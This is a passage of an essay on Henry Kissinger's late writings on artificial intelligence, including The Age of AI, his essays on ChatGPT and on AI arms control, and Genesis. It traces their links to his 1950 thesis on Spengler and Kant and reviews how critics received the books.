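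The essay also helps identify which parts of the book Kissinger wrote. The chapter on the history of reason repeats the essay's complaint about lost solitude and lonely roads, in some places nearly word for word, so these pages can safely be attributed to him. His two co-authors very likely wrote the long account of neural networks. Authorship is less clear for most of the book, where a resemblance to the thesis is weak evidence about Kissinger.

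### What the machines seemed to know

*The Age of AI* opens with three systems that were new at the time. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, received only the rules of chess and trained against itself for four hours. In late 2017 it played a hundred games against Stockfish, then the strongest chess program, winning twenty-eight and drawing the rest. It sacrificed pieces that human players considered vital, including its queen.

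Researchers at MIT trained the second system on about two thousand molecules whose effect on bacteria they knew. They then had it search 61,000 others for molecules that it predicted would work as antibiotics without being toxic, and that did not look like any existing antibiotic. Only one met all three conditions, and they named it halicin. The third system was OpenAI's GPT-3, which continued whatever text a user gave it. In reply to some philosophers' comments on its abilities, it wrote that it was "a language model, and not a reasoning machine like yourself".

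Kissinger and his colleagues thought such systems might be detecting parts of reality that people cannot perceive. To show why this would matter, they trace the history of Western reason from Plato through the medieval church, the printing press and the Enlightenment to quantum physics. Kant is central to this history. He argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that people know the world only as their minds filter it, and cannot know the thing-in-itself, reality apart from any observer. They write that this hardly seemed to matter for two centuries because people had no other way to perceive reality, but that AI might now offer one.

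This is a doubtful use of Kant. A machine works on measurements people have taken with instruments, and for Kant those belong to the world of appearances as much as what we see with our eyes. AI may find patterns in these measurements that people would miss, but that does not bring it closer to the thing-in-itself.

The Age of AI also draws on a different side of Kant than Kissinger's 1950 thesis, which relied on him as a philosopher of freedom and duty. The book's chapter on the history of reason discusses Kant's theory of knowledge and his essay on peace but not his moral law. The closest link between the two works is the thesis's claim that a scientist "can find in nature only what he puts in it" by framing a hypothesis. According to the book, the researchers' choice of compounds and attributes was crucial to discovering the antibiotic halicin, so they had put a good deal in. The discovery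 can look like a counterexample because the program also used features of molecules that nobody had specified.

Neither Spengler nor Toynbee appears in the preface or first six chapters of *The Age of AI*, although its history of reason would have been the natural place for them. That history follows the sequence of classical, medieval and modern ages that Spengler wanted to abolish. Edward Gibbon, the historian of Rome's decline, does appear in these chapters, but only for his description of pagan gods. The book also returns to the Spanish conquest, this time in Mexico. It describes Europeans who met the Aztecs and had to ask whether a separate culture could have its own valid experience of reality. In 2018 Kissinger had put humanity in the place of the conquered, but the book puts it in the place of the explorers.

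*The Age of AI* does sound like Spengler when it warns that societies that train different AIs may drift into "mutually unintelligible realities". Spengler believed that Cultures had always been closed to one another in this way, a view Kissinger had argued against. In the book, the separation would be new, caused by technology and rivalry.

### Confining, partnering, deferring

Kissinger and colleagues give humanity three options, "confining AI, partnering with it, or deferring to it", and expect people to choose among them case by case. For example, someone must decide before an in-flight emergency whether the AI copilot defers to the human or the human to the AI.

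Confining AI means restricting it to certain tasks and leaving the final judgement to people. Kissinger and his co-authors doubt that a single company or country could keep such limits if its rivals did not, so the limits would have to cover a whole society or several. In a partnership, people set the problem, the machine searches where they cannot, and they then try to understand what it has found, as chess players did with AlphaZero. The co-authors fear deference, in which people may come to treat a machine's answers as "oracular pronouncements" and a "re-enchantment of the world" may follow.

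That phrase can be compared with Spengler's Second Religiousness, but in *The Age of AI* people defer to the machine because its results are so good, not because they have tired of reason. Kissinger's thesis described civilizations as slowly losing their enchantment, and the book reverses that process without mentioning it. The sociologist Max Weber famously used "disenchantment" for the effect of modern science, and he is a more obvious source.

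The book is most fatalistic about AI's progress. In 2019 the three authors had called the AI revolution "unstoppable". In the book, they write that AI's advancement "may be inevitable" but "its ultimate destination is not". *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, a shorter essay by the same three, replaces "may be" with "is". They warn that attempts to stop would only hand the future to bolder people.

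This division is surprisingly close to Spengler's distinction between Destiny and Incident, which Kissinger had rejected as a guide to action. But The Age of AI considers the advance inevitable for a different reason, which is that no major country can safely ignore a technology its rivals are developing. Agreements can change the incentives behind this competition, as the book accepts when it calls for limits on AI weapons.

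The Age of AI makes its strongest defence of human agency in its chapter on security. The chapter says that the arms treaties of the Cold War "were not historical inevitabilities" but "products of human agency". It also describes how the powers of 1914 made war unavoidable through their own mobilisation plans, and warns that automated weapons could do the same. On this view, people create necessity by leaving decisions too late. Kissinger's career makes it plausible that he wrote these pages, though nothing in the book confirms it.

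The same chapter contains the words "recognition of limits", the basis of Kissinger's ethics in 1950. In the book, the phrase means that each power must accept some responsibility for the general peace if it wants to avoid constant crises. This meaning is closer to the Hobbesian prudence he had once thought inferior.

Kissinger and colleagues also write that more and more people can build AI, while the ranks of those who think about its social, philosophical and spiritual implications remain "dangerously thin". This reverses Spengler's prediction about the flight of the engineers.

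### Reception

The political scientist Joseph Nye, reviewing the book for Project Syndicate, called it fascinating and took its main warning to be that AI would challenge the primacy of human reason. Æther's *The Age of AI*, a review from the US Air Force's university press, also called the book fascinating and praised its broad approach. TechTalks' *Wisdom beyond AI doom and acceleration* (2024) criticized the book's "doubtful philosophical explanations" of why AI threatens human identity. The reviewer had hoped for a practical book on business and policy.

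*Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, was the most thorough attack on the book. The reviewer admired Kissinger's 2018 essay but thought the book had lost the essay's alarm. The reviewer found "a deep current of technological determinism" and a bias in favour of AI, and complained that the book had taken from Kant only the limits of knowledge. Kant had also told people to dare to use their own understanding and warned them against guardians who would do their thinking for them.

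The review's point about Kant is good, and its charge of determinism is fair when applied to the spread of AI. But it goes too far in claiming that *The Age of AI* wants people simply to accept an unexplained refusal of credit or a job interview. The book says that such an experience may be "efficient but not always fulfilling", and it calls for qualified, named human beings to give reasons for any significant public decision.

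Critics also noted the co-authors' affiliations. Gizmodo's *Here's What Henry Kissinger Thinks About the Future of Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that Schmidt had helped to lead the National Security Commission on AI, whose first report opposed calls for a global ban on AI weapons and favoured closer ties between the military and private industry. The article also found the book full of American exceptionalism. The book's main text mentions the commission as a useful government effort but leaves out Schmidt's part in it. Many of the book's success stories, including AlphaZero, machine translation, better search results and cheaper cooling for data centres, come from Google or its subsidiary DeepMind. Huttenlocher sat on the board of Amazon, according to the book's biographical note.

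## Kissinger's last writings on AI and Genesis, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. Three months later, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher responded with the essay *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* in The Wall Street Journal. In 2018, Kissinger had worried mainly about machines that reach the right result but cannot explain it. ChatGPT was such a machine, and it wrote fluent prose. More than a million people signed up to use it within days of its release.

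Kissinger and his two co-authors argued that science since the Enlightenment had advanced in steps that other people could test and teach, so knowledge and understanding grew together. A language model instead learns patterns from vast amounts of text and answers within seconds, and nobody can trace the reasons for a given answer. They concluded that complex AI "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding".

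They also asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts on technology. The list looked plausible, but only one title was real, and its date was wrong. They expected people to believe such answers anyway. People already trust automated systems too readily (automation bias), and the co-authors thought confident prose with no visible author would make this worse.

They feared that an apparently all-knowing AI might set off "a resurgence in mystic religiosity", and recalled how whole populations had submitted to ideologies in the twentieth century. They asked, "Can we learn, quickly enough, to challenge rather than obey?" They wanted schools to teach people to interrogate AI, and societies to decide which questions to reserve for human thought.

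### Machine authority and the Second Religiousness

The remark about mystic religiosity is probably the closest Kissinger's AI writings come to Spengler's Second Religiousness, which Kissinger had summarised in his thesis as a "flight from reason".

But the causes are almost opposite. Spengler's late city-dwellers turn to faith because there are no questions left for reason to answer, whereas Kissinger and his co-authors feared that people would submit because AI, itself a product of reason, had discovered more than they could understand. Spengler also expected a return to the religion of the Culture's youth, while the 2023 essay describes a new way of knowing that is "neither human reason nor faith". And Kissinger had fled Nazi Germany, so he had reason to fear mass obedience without having read Spengler.

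His interest in the subject may also have come from trying the technology himself. Losey, in *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, retells Schmidt's story that Kissinger asked Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to let him try its latest models. Kissinger prompted the AI for a new religion that would spread rapidly today, and the detailed plan he got astonished him. Losey does not date the episode, so it may have happened after the essay. A planned religion also differs from what Spengler described, because he thought late peoples drift back into belief without anyone planning it.

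The essay names only one of the thesis's three thinkers, Kant. The co-authors write that global harmonisation will have to come "either by perception or by catastrophe", as Kant predicted. Kissinger had used the same idea at the end of *On China*, so he very likely contributed it here. In 1950 he had distrusted this forecast but accepted Kant's moral law, which the 2023 essay leaves out.

Gizmodo ridiculed the prediction of religious mysticism, noting that ChatGPT could not do elementary arithmetic. Roger Berkowitz, who writes for Bard College's Hannah Arendt Center, took the essay more seriously. In *The New Human-Machine World* (2023), he wrote that knowledge was again becoming something people cannot grasp, though it now belonged to an inhuman intelligence rather than to God.

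### Unexplained results in 2026

Gizmodo's point about arithmetic no longer holds, and the mathematics AI has produced since is a good test of the essay's claim about understanding. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the problem's size. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. People could therefore follow the AI's discovery well enough to simplify it, which made it the kind of testable, teachable knowledge that Kissinger and his co-authors had associated with the Enlightenment.

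It is much less clear how a model finds such a proof. Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside AI models, and one of its members, Jack Lindsey, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, but does not yet consider the tools for doing this reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

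Kissinger made the point more carefully in *Genesis*, his last book, written with Schmidt and Craig Mundie. In a passage collected on Goodreads' *Genesis Quotes*, they write that machine learning lets people know new things without understanding "how the discoveries were made". Lindsey's account supports this narrower claim. The problem matters less in mathematics, where anyone can check a proof regardless of how it was found, than when a machine recommends a medical treatment or a military strike. People who cannot see the machine's reasons for such a recommendation have to rely on its past record.

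### Arms control and the lessons of the Cold War

Kissinger spent part of his last year urging governments to limit AI. In May 2023 he told CBS that he was trying to call attention to the importance of a new technology, as he had done with nuclear weapons (Fortune, 2023). Later that month, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that the United States and China were powers of a type for which "historically, a military confrontation was inevitable", but that mutually assured destruction and AI made this case different.

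In 1950 Kissinger argued that historical necessity could not be used to predict events or choose a course of action. By 2023 he was willing to call a pattern inevitable, but only to explain why leaders should not expect it to repeat. Because new weapons could suspend this pattern, its necessity was much weaker than the kind Spengler described.

He developed the argument with Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist known for his work on wars between rising and established powers. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) pointed out that nobody in 1945 expected almost eight decades without another nuclear attack. They credited much of this to American leadership. The superpowers first found a shared interest in keeping the bomb from other countries. Once neither could attack without being destroyed, they also accepted limits on their own weapons.

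Kissinger and Allison thought AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons because private companies develop it, inspectors cannot count it as they count warheads, and it advances too quickly for negotiations that last decades. They proposed that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discuss the risks privately that November, with scientists from both countries advising them afterwards. In the longer run, they wanted an international agency for AI like the one for atomic energy.

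They wrote that leaders "must act now", although nobody can know what the future holds. Kissinger had told James Reston much the same in 1974. Their warning that history "is not a cookbook" adapts a line from his 1979 memoirs, so at least some of this argument is recognisably his.

They were more fatalistic about the technology itself, believing that people could regulate the AI race but not stop it. They rejected Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI because, they argued, no great power had ever given up a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival.

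Kissinger and Allison treat 78 years of peace as evidence that Cold War methods worked, but some of that peace may have been luck, and a later nuclear war would make the same methods look reckless. The young Kissinger had criticized Spengler for the same weakness, judging actions by their success although the verdict can change with time.

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Kissinger died two weeks later, on 29 November, aged 100.

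### How Genesis was finished

*Genesis* (Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, 2024) came out a year after Kissinger's death. Mundie had been a senior research executive at Microsoft. The title page adds "with Eleanor Runde", whom Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher had thanked in the ChatGPT essay for her research.

Mundie and Schmidt write in a memorial at the front of *Genesis*, reprinted in the Czech edition (Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, 2025), that Kissinger worked on the book until his death. They say they completed it at his request and tried to preserve his thinking and voice. Losey reports that Schmidt said in an interview that Kissinger led the writing and editing and finished the last chapter in the week before he died. Both accounts may be true, but neither shows how much Mundie and Schmidt changed the text afterwards.

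Niall Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, wrote the foreword to *Genesis*. He attributes the book's optimism to Mundie and Schmidt, and he recognises Kissinger in its repeated warnings and its conclusion. He traces Kissinger's interest in AI to his 1957 book on nuclear weapons and a 1968 paper on how computers might help officials who had too much information. Ferguson wrote at length about Kissinger's undergraduate thesis in his biography but does not mention it in the foreword.

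Mundie and Schmidt call Kissinger a philosopher of history above all. They contrast the optimist, who wants people to control their own lives, with the pessimist, who feels the pressure of natural laws and historical cycles. The wording, which sounds a little like Spengler, is theirs, not Kissinger's, and the writer they quote is the French novelist Romain Rolland.

### Politics and security

Ferguson also quotes a passage in which the co-authors ask whether AI might lead to a dark enlightenment. Publishers Weekly's review of *Genesis* (2024) quotes them on the same worry, that AI might bring back "a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority". People would defer to AI because it knew more than they did, as in the ChatGPT essay, and not because they had lost interest in reason, as in Spengler.

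The book is bleaker about security. *Foreign Affairs* published an extract, "War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" (2024), in which Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie consider what a country would do if it were first to build an AI more intelligent than people. It might first want to stop anyone else from having one. Its rivals would expect this, so each side would have a reason to hide its work, sabotage the other's and put speed before safety, which could become very dangerous even if nobody wanted a war.

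The co-authors call the long struggle to stop any one state from dominating the rest a "law of nature", but they also write that the nation-state is only a few centuries old and "not the preordained unit of social organization". They suggest that AI companies might take over some of its functions, or that small groups might use freely available AI to govern and defend themselves. Religious denomination might matter more to people than citizenship, and the groups would compete for users' loyalty instead of land.

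This last possibility resembles a more specific idea of Spengler's than the Second Religiousness, namely that in the Magian Culture of the Near East a nation was a community of believers and not the population of a territory. Kissinger had summarised this idea in his thesis, but Spengler applied it only to that Culture and not to the old age of every Civilization. The co-authors take the possibility seriously for a simpler reason, which is that Christianity, Islam and Hinduism have all been larger and lasted longer than any state.

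The fear of corporate rule in *Genesis* is harder to match with Spengler. He expected money to give way to Caesarism and its private armies, whereas *Genesis* suggests that companies might gain military power through their technology.

The passage on peace has a closer connection with Kant. The co-authors hope AI could find settlements people have missed. They suggest that human selfishness might help, because people who distrust one another may accept an impartial machine, as a divorcing couple accepts a mediator. This recalls Kant's argument in *Eternal Peace* about selfish people and law, and Kissinger's 1950 reply that a guaranteed peace would make the duty to work for it meaningless.

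Kissinger's 1950 objection also applies if a machine brings the peace. The co-authors nearly make it themselves when they say it would be "crushing to human pride" to learn that a solution had always existed and people had never thought of it, though his objection concerned duty more than pride. They later accept that only AI can manage some of its own risks in defence and diplomacy, which gives up much of the human agency they defend elsewhere.

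### Who should adapt, and what dignity means

The last part of *Genesis* centers on a question that Losey quotes: "Will we become more like them, or will they become more like us?" People might try to keep up with AI through brain implants or changes to their DNA. Kissinger and his co-authors consider such extreme redesign generally undesirable and warn that it might leave people more limited than before. They would rather make AI more like people, which requires working out what human nature is and how to encode it in machines.

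They admit that this is difficult. According to The Washington Times (2024), they do not think good and evil are self-evident, and they would prefer that no AI surpass human intelligence unless it is properly aligned with humanity. They also say that people cannot count on keeping control if humans and machines evolve together over the long term.

*Genesis* recommends defining dignity as a starting point. Without a definition, it argues, nobody could say whether an AI had become a being of dignity or could fully take the place of a person. It leaves open whether an AI could belong to a separate category, with a similar dignity and a claim to its own standard of treatment. This is a considerable change from the ChatGPT essay, in which Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wanted to make sure that machines "remain objects".

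Losey connects the idea with Kant's rule that people must never treat others merely as means. He also reports Schmidt's view that seeing the Ahlem concentration camp led Kissinger to dedicate his life to preventing the horrors of war. The Kantian reading is plausible, since Kissinger had based the ethics of his thesis on treating people as ends. But Kant attributed dignity to rational beings in general, which could include a rational machine.

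The thesis is less helpful on machines. Kissinger had based morality on inward freedom, which he admitted nobody can prove. If he was right, watching an AI's behavior could never settle whether it had dignity. Dignity in this sense has also been a standard term in human rights since 1945, so Mundie or Schmidt, rather than Kissinger, could easily have proposed it.

Losey also quotes the co-authors' demand that people "retain and exercise the power of conscious choice". This idea is near the centre of Kissinger's 1950 thesis, but there he thought that people could be inwardly free whatever happened around them, even in a declining civilization. In *Genesis*, people have to keep exercising their power of choice, and could lose it by handing too many decisions to machines.

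### Passive people

The co-authors worry that many people could become "primarily passive consumers of AI-generated content". Spengler's account of a Civilization also ends with passive people, villagers who live through history without making it after the Civilization has exhausted itself.

The two kinds of passivity have little in common beyond that. Spengler's villagers are poor and live from hand to mouth, while the passive people in *Genesis* have everything they need. *Genesis* compares a life without compulsory work to the lives of "the rich and the retired". The crowds of Spengler's late city, who he thought lived for bread and circuses, would be a better match, but that phrase comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, and any educated writer might use the same image.

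Spengler also thought the passivity was final. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie expect it to be mostly a problem of transition, and they trust human instinct to lead people back to activity, working "not for pay, but for pleasure and pride". This is more cheerful than anything in the thesis, but it rests on very little evidence, because nobody has yet seen what a whole society does when it no longer needs to work.

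A passage quoted on Goodreads links *Genesis* more tangibly to Kissinger's 1950 thesis. In it, *Genesis* cites Tolstoy's remark that life would become impossible if reason could rule it. The thesis had used Tolstoy for a different point, that actions look more determined as time passes. The remark in *Genesis* is closer to Spengler, who thought people were already in decline once they needed reasons for living. But it is one of Tolstoy's better-known sentences, and drawing on *War and Peace* in both works does not show Spengler's influence.

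*Genesis* and the thesis describe opposite dangers involving machines. In the paragraph that Kissinger took from Spengler, machinery decays because gifted people lose interest in it. In *Genesis*, the danger is that AI becomes more capable than its makers and no longer depends on their understanding. If AI eventually does its own engineering, Spengler's argument would no longer apply, because a loss of interest among human engineers would not stop it.

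The conclusion of *Genesis*, where Ferguson recognised Kissinger's hand, treats the future as open. "One needs self-doubt to have knowledge, but self-confidence to act," the co-authors write, which is close to the contrast Kissinger drew in 1974 between the historian and the statesman. They reject the view that humanity is in its final act and end with a call for "sober optimism". They fear for the whole human species and say little there about the ageing of the West.

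### Reviews

Some reviewers thought *Genesis* made AI's progress look more certain than it was. Publishers Weekly objected to its "faith in the inevitability of technological progress", and Library Journal complained that it presented AI as an unstoppable force without persuasive arguments. This is a fair criticism of the book's reasoning, although AI has since advanced quickly enough to make the co-authors' expectations look better than the evidence they gave. Neither objection applies to their claim that people can still choose how to use AI.

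Kirkus Reviews (2024) called the insights in *Genesis* "astute if often oddball" and noted that leaders might object to surrendering their free will to a machine that was always right. The New York Journal of Books review identified the need to align AI with human values as the book's key insight. Daniel S. Smith suggested that the co-authors' interests might influence their optimism. Coleman (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, was more admiring and called the book a "profound collaboration".

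*Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called it "a frustrating book" that was mostly right about the importance of AI. The reviewer found the style peculiarly alien and wondered whether Kissinger's German intellectual heritage was part of the reason. Losey, writing in 2025, mentioned the thesis by name, but only as an example of how much Kissinger wrote when he was young. He linked the book's pages on dignity to Kant and did not discuss Spengler.
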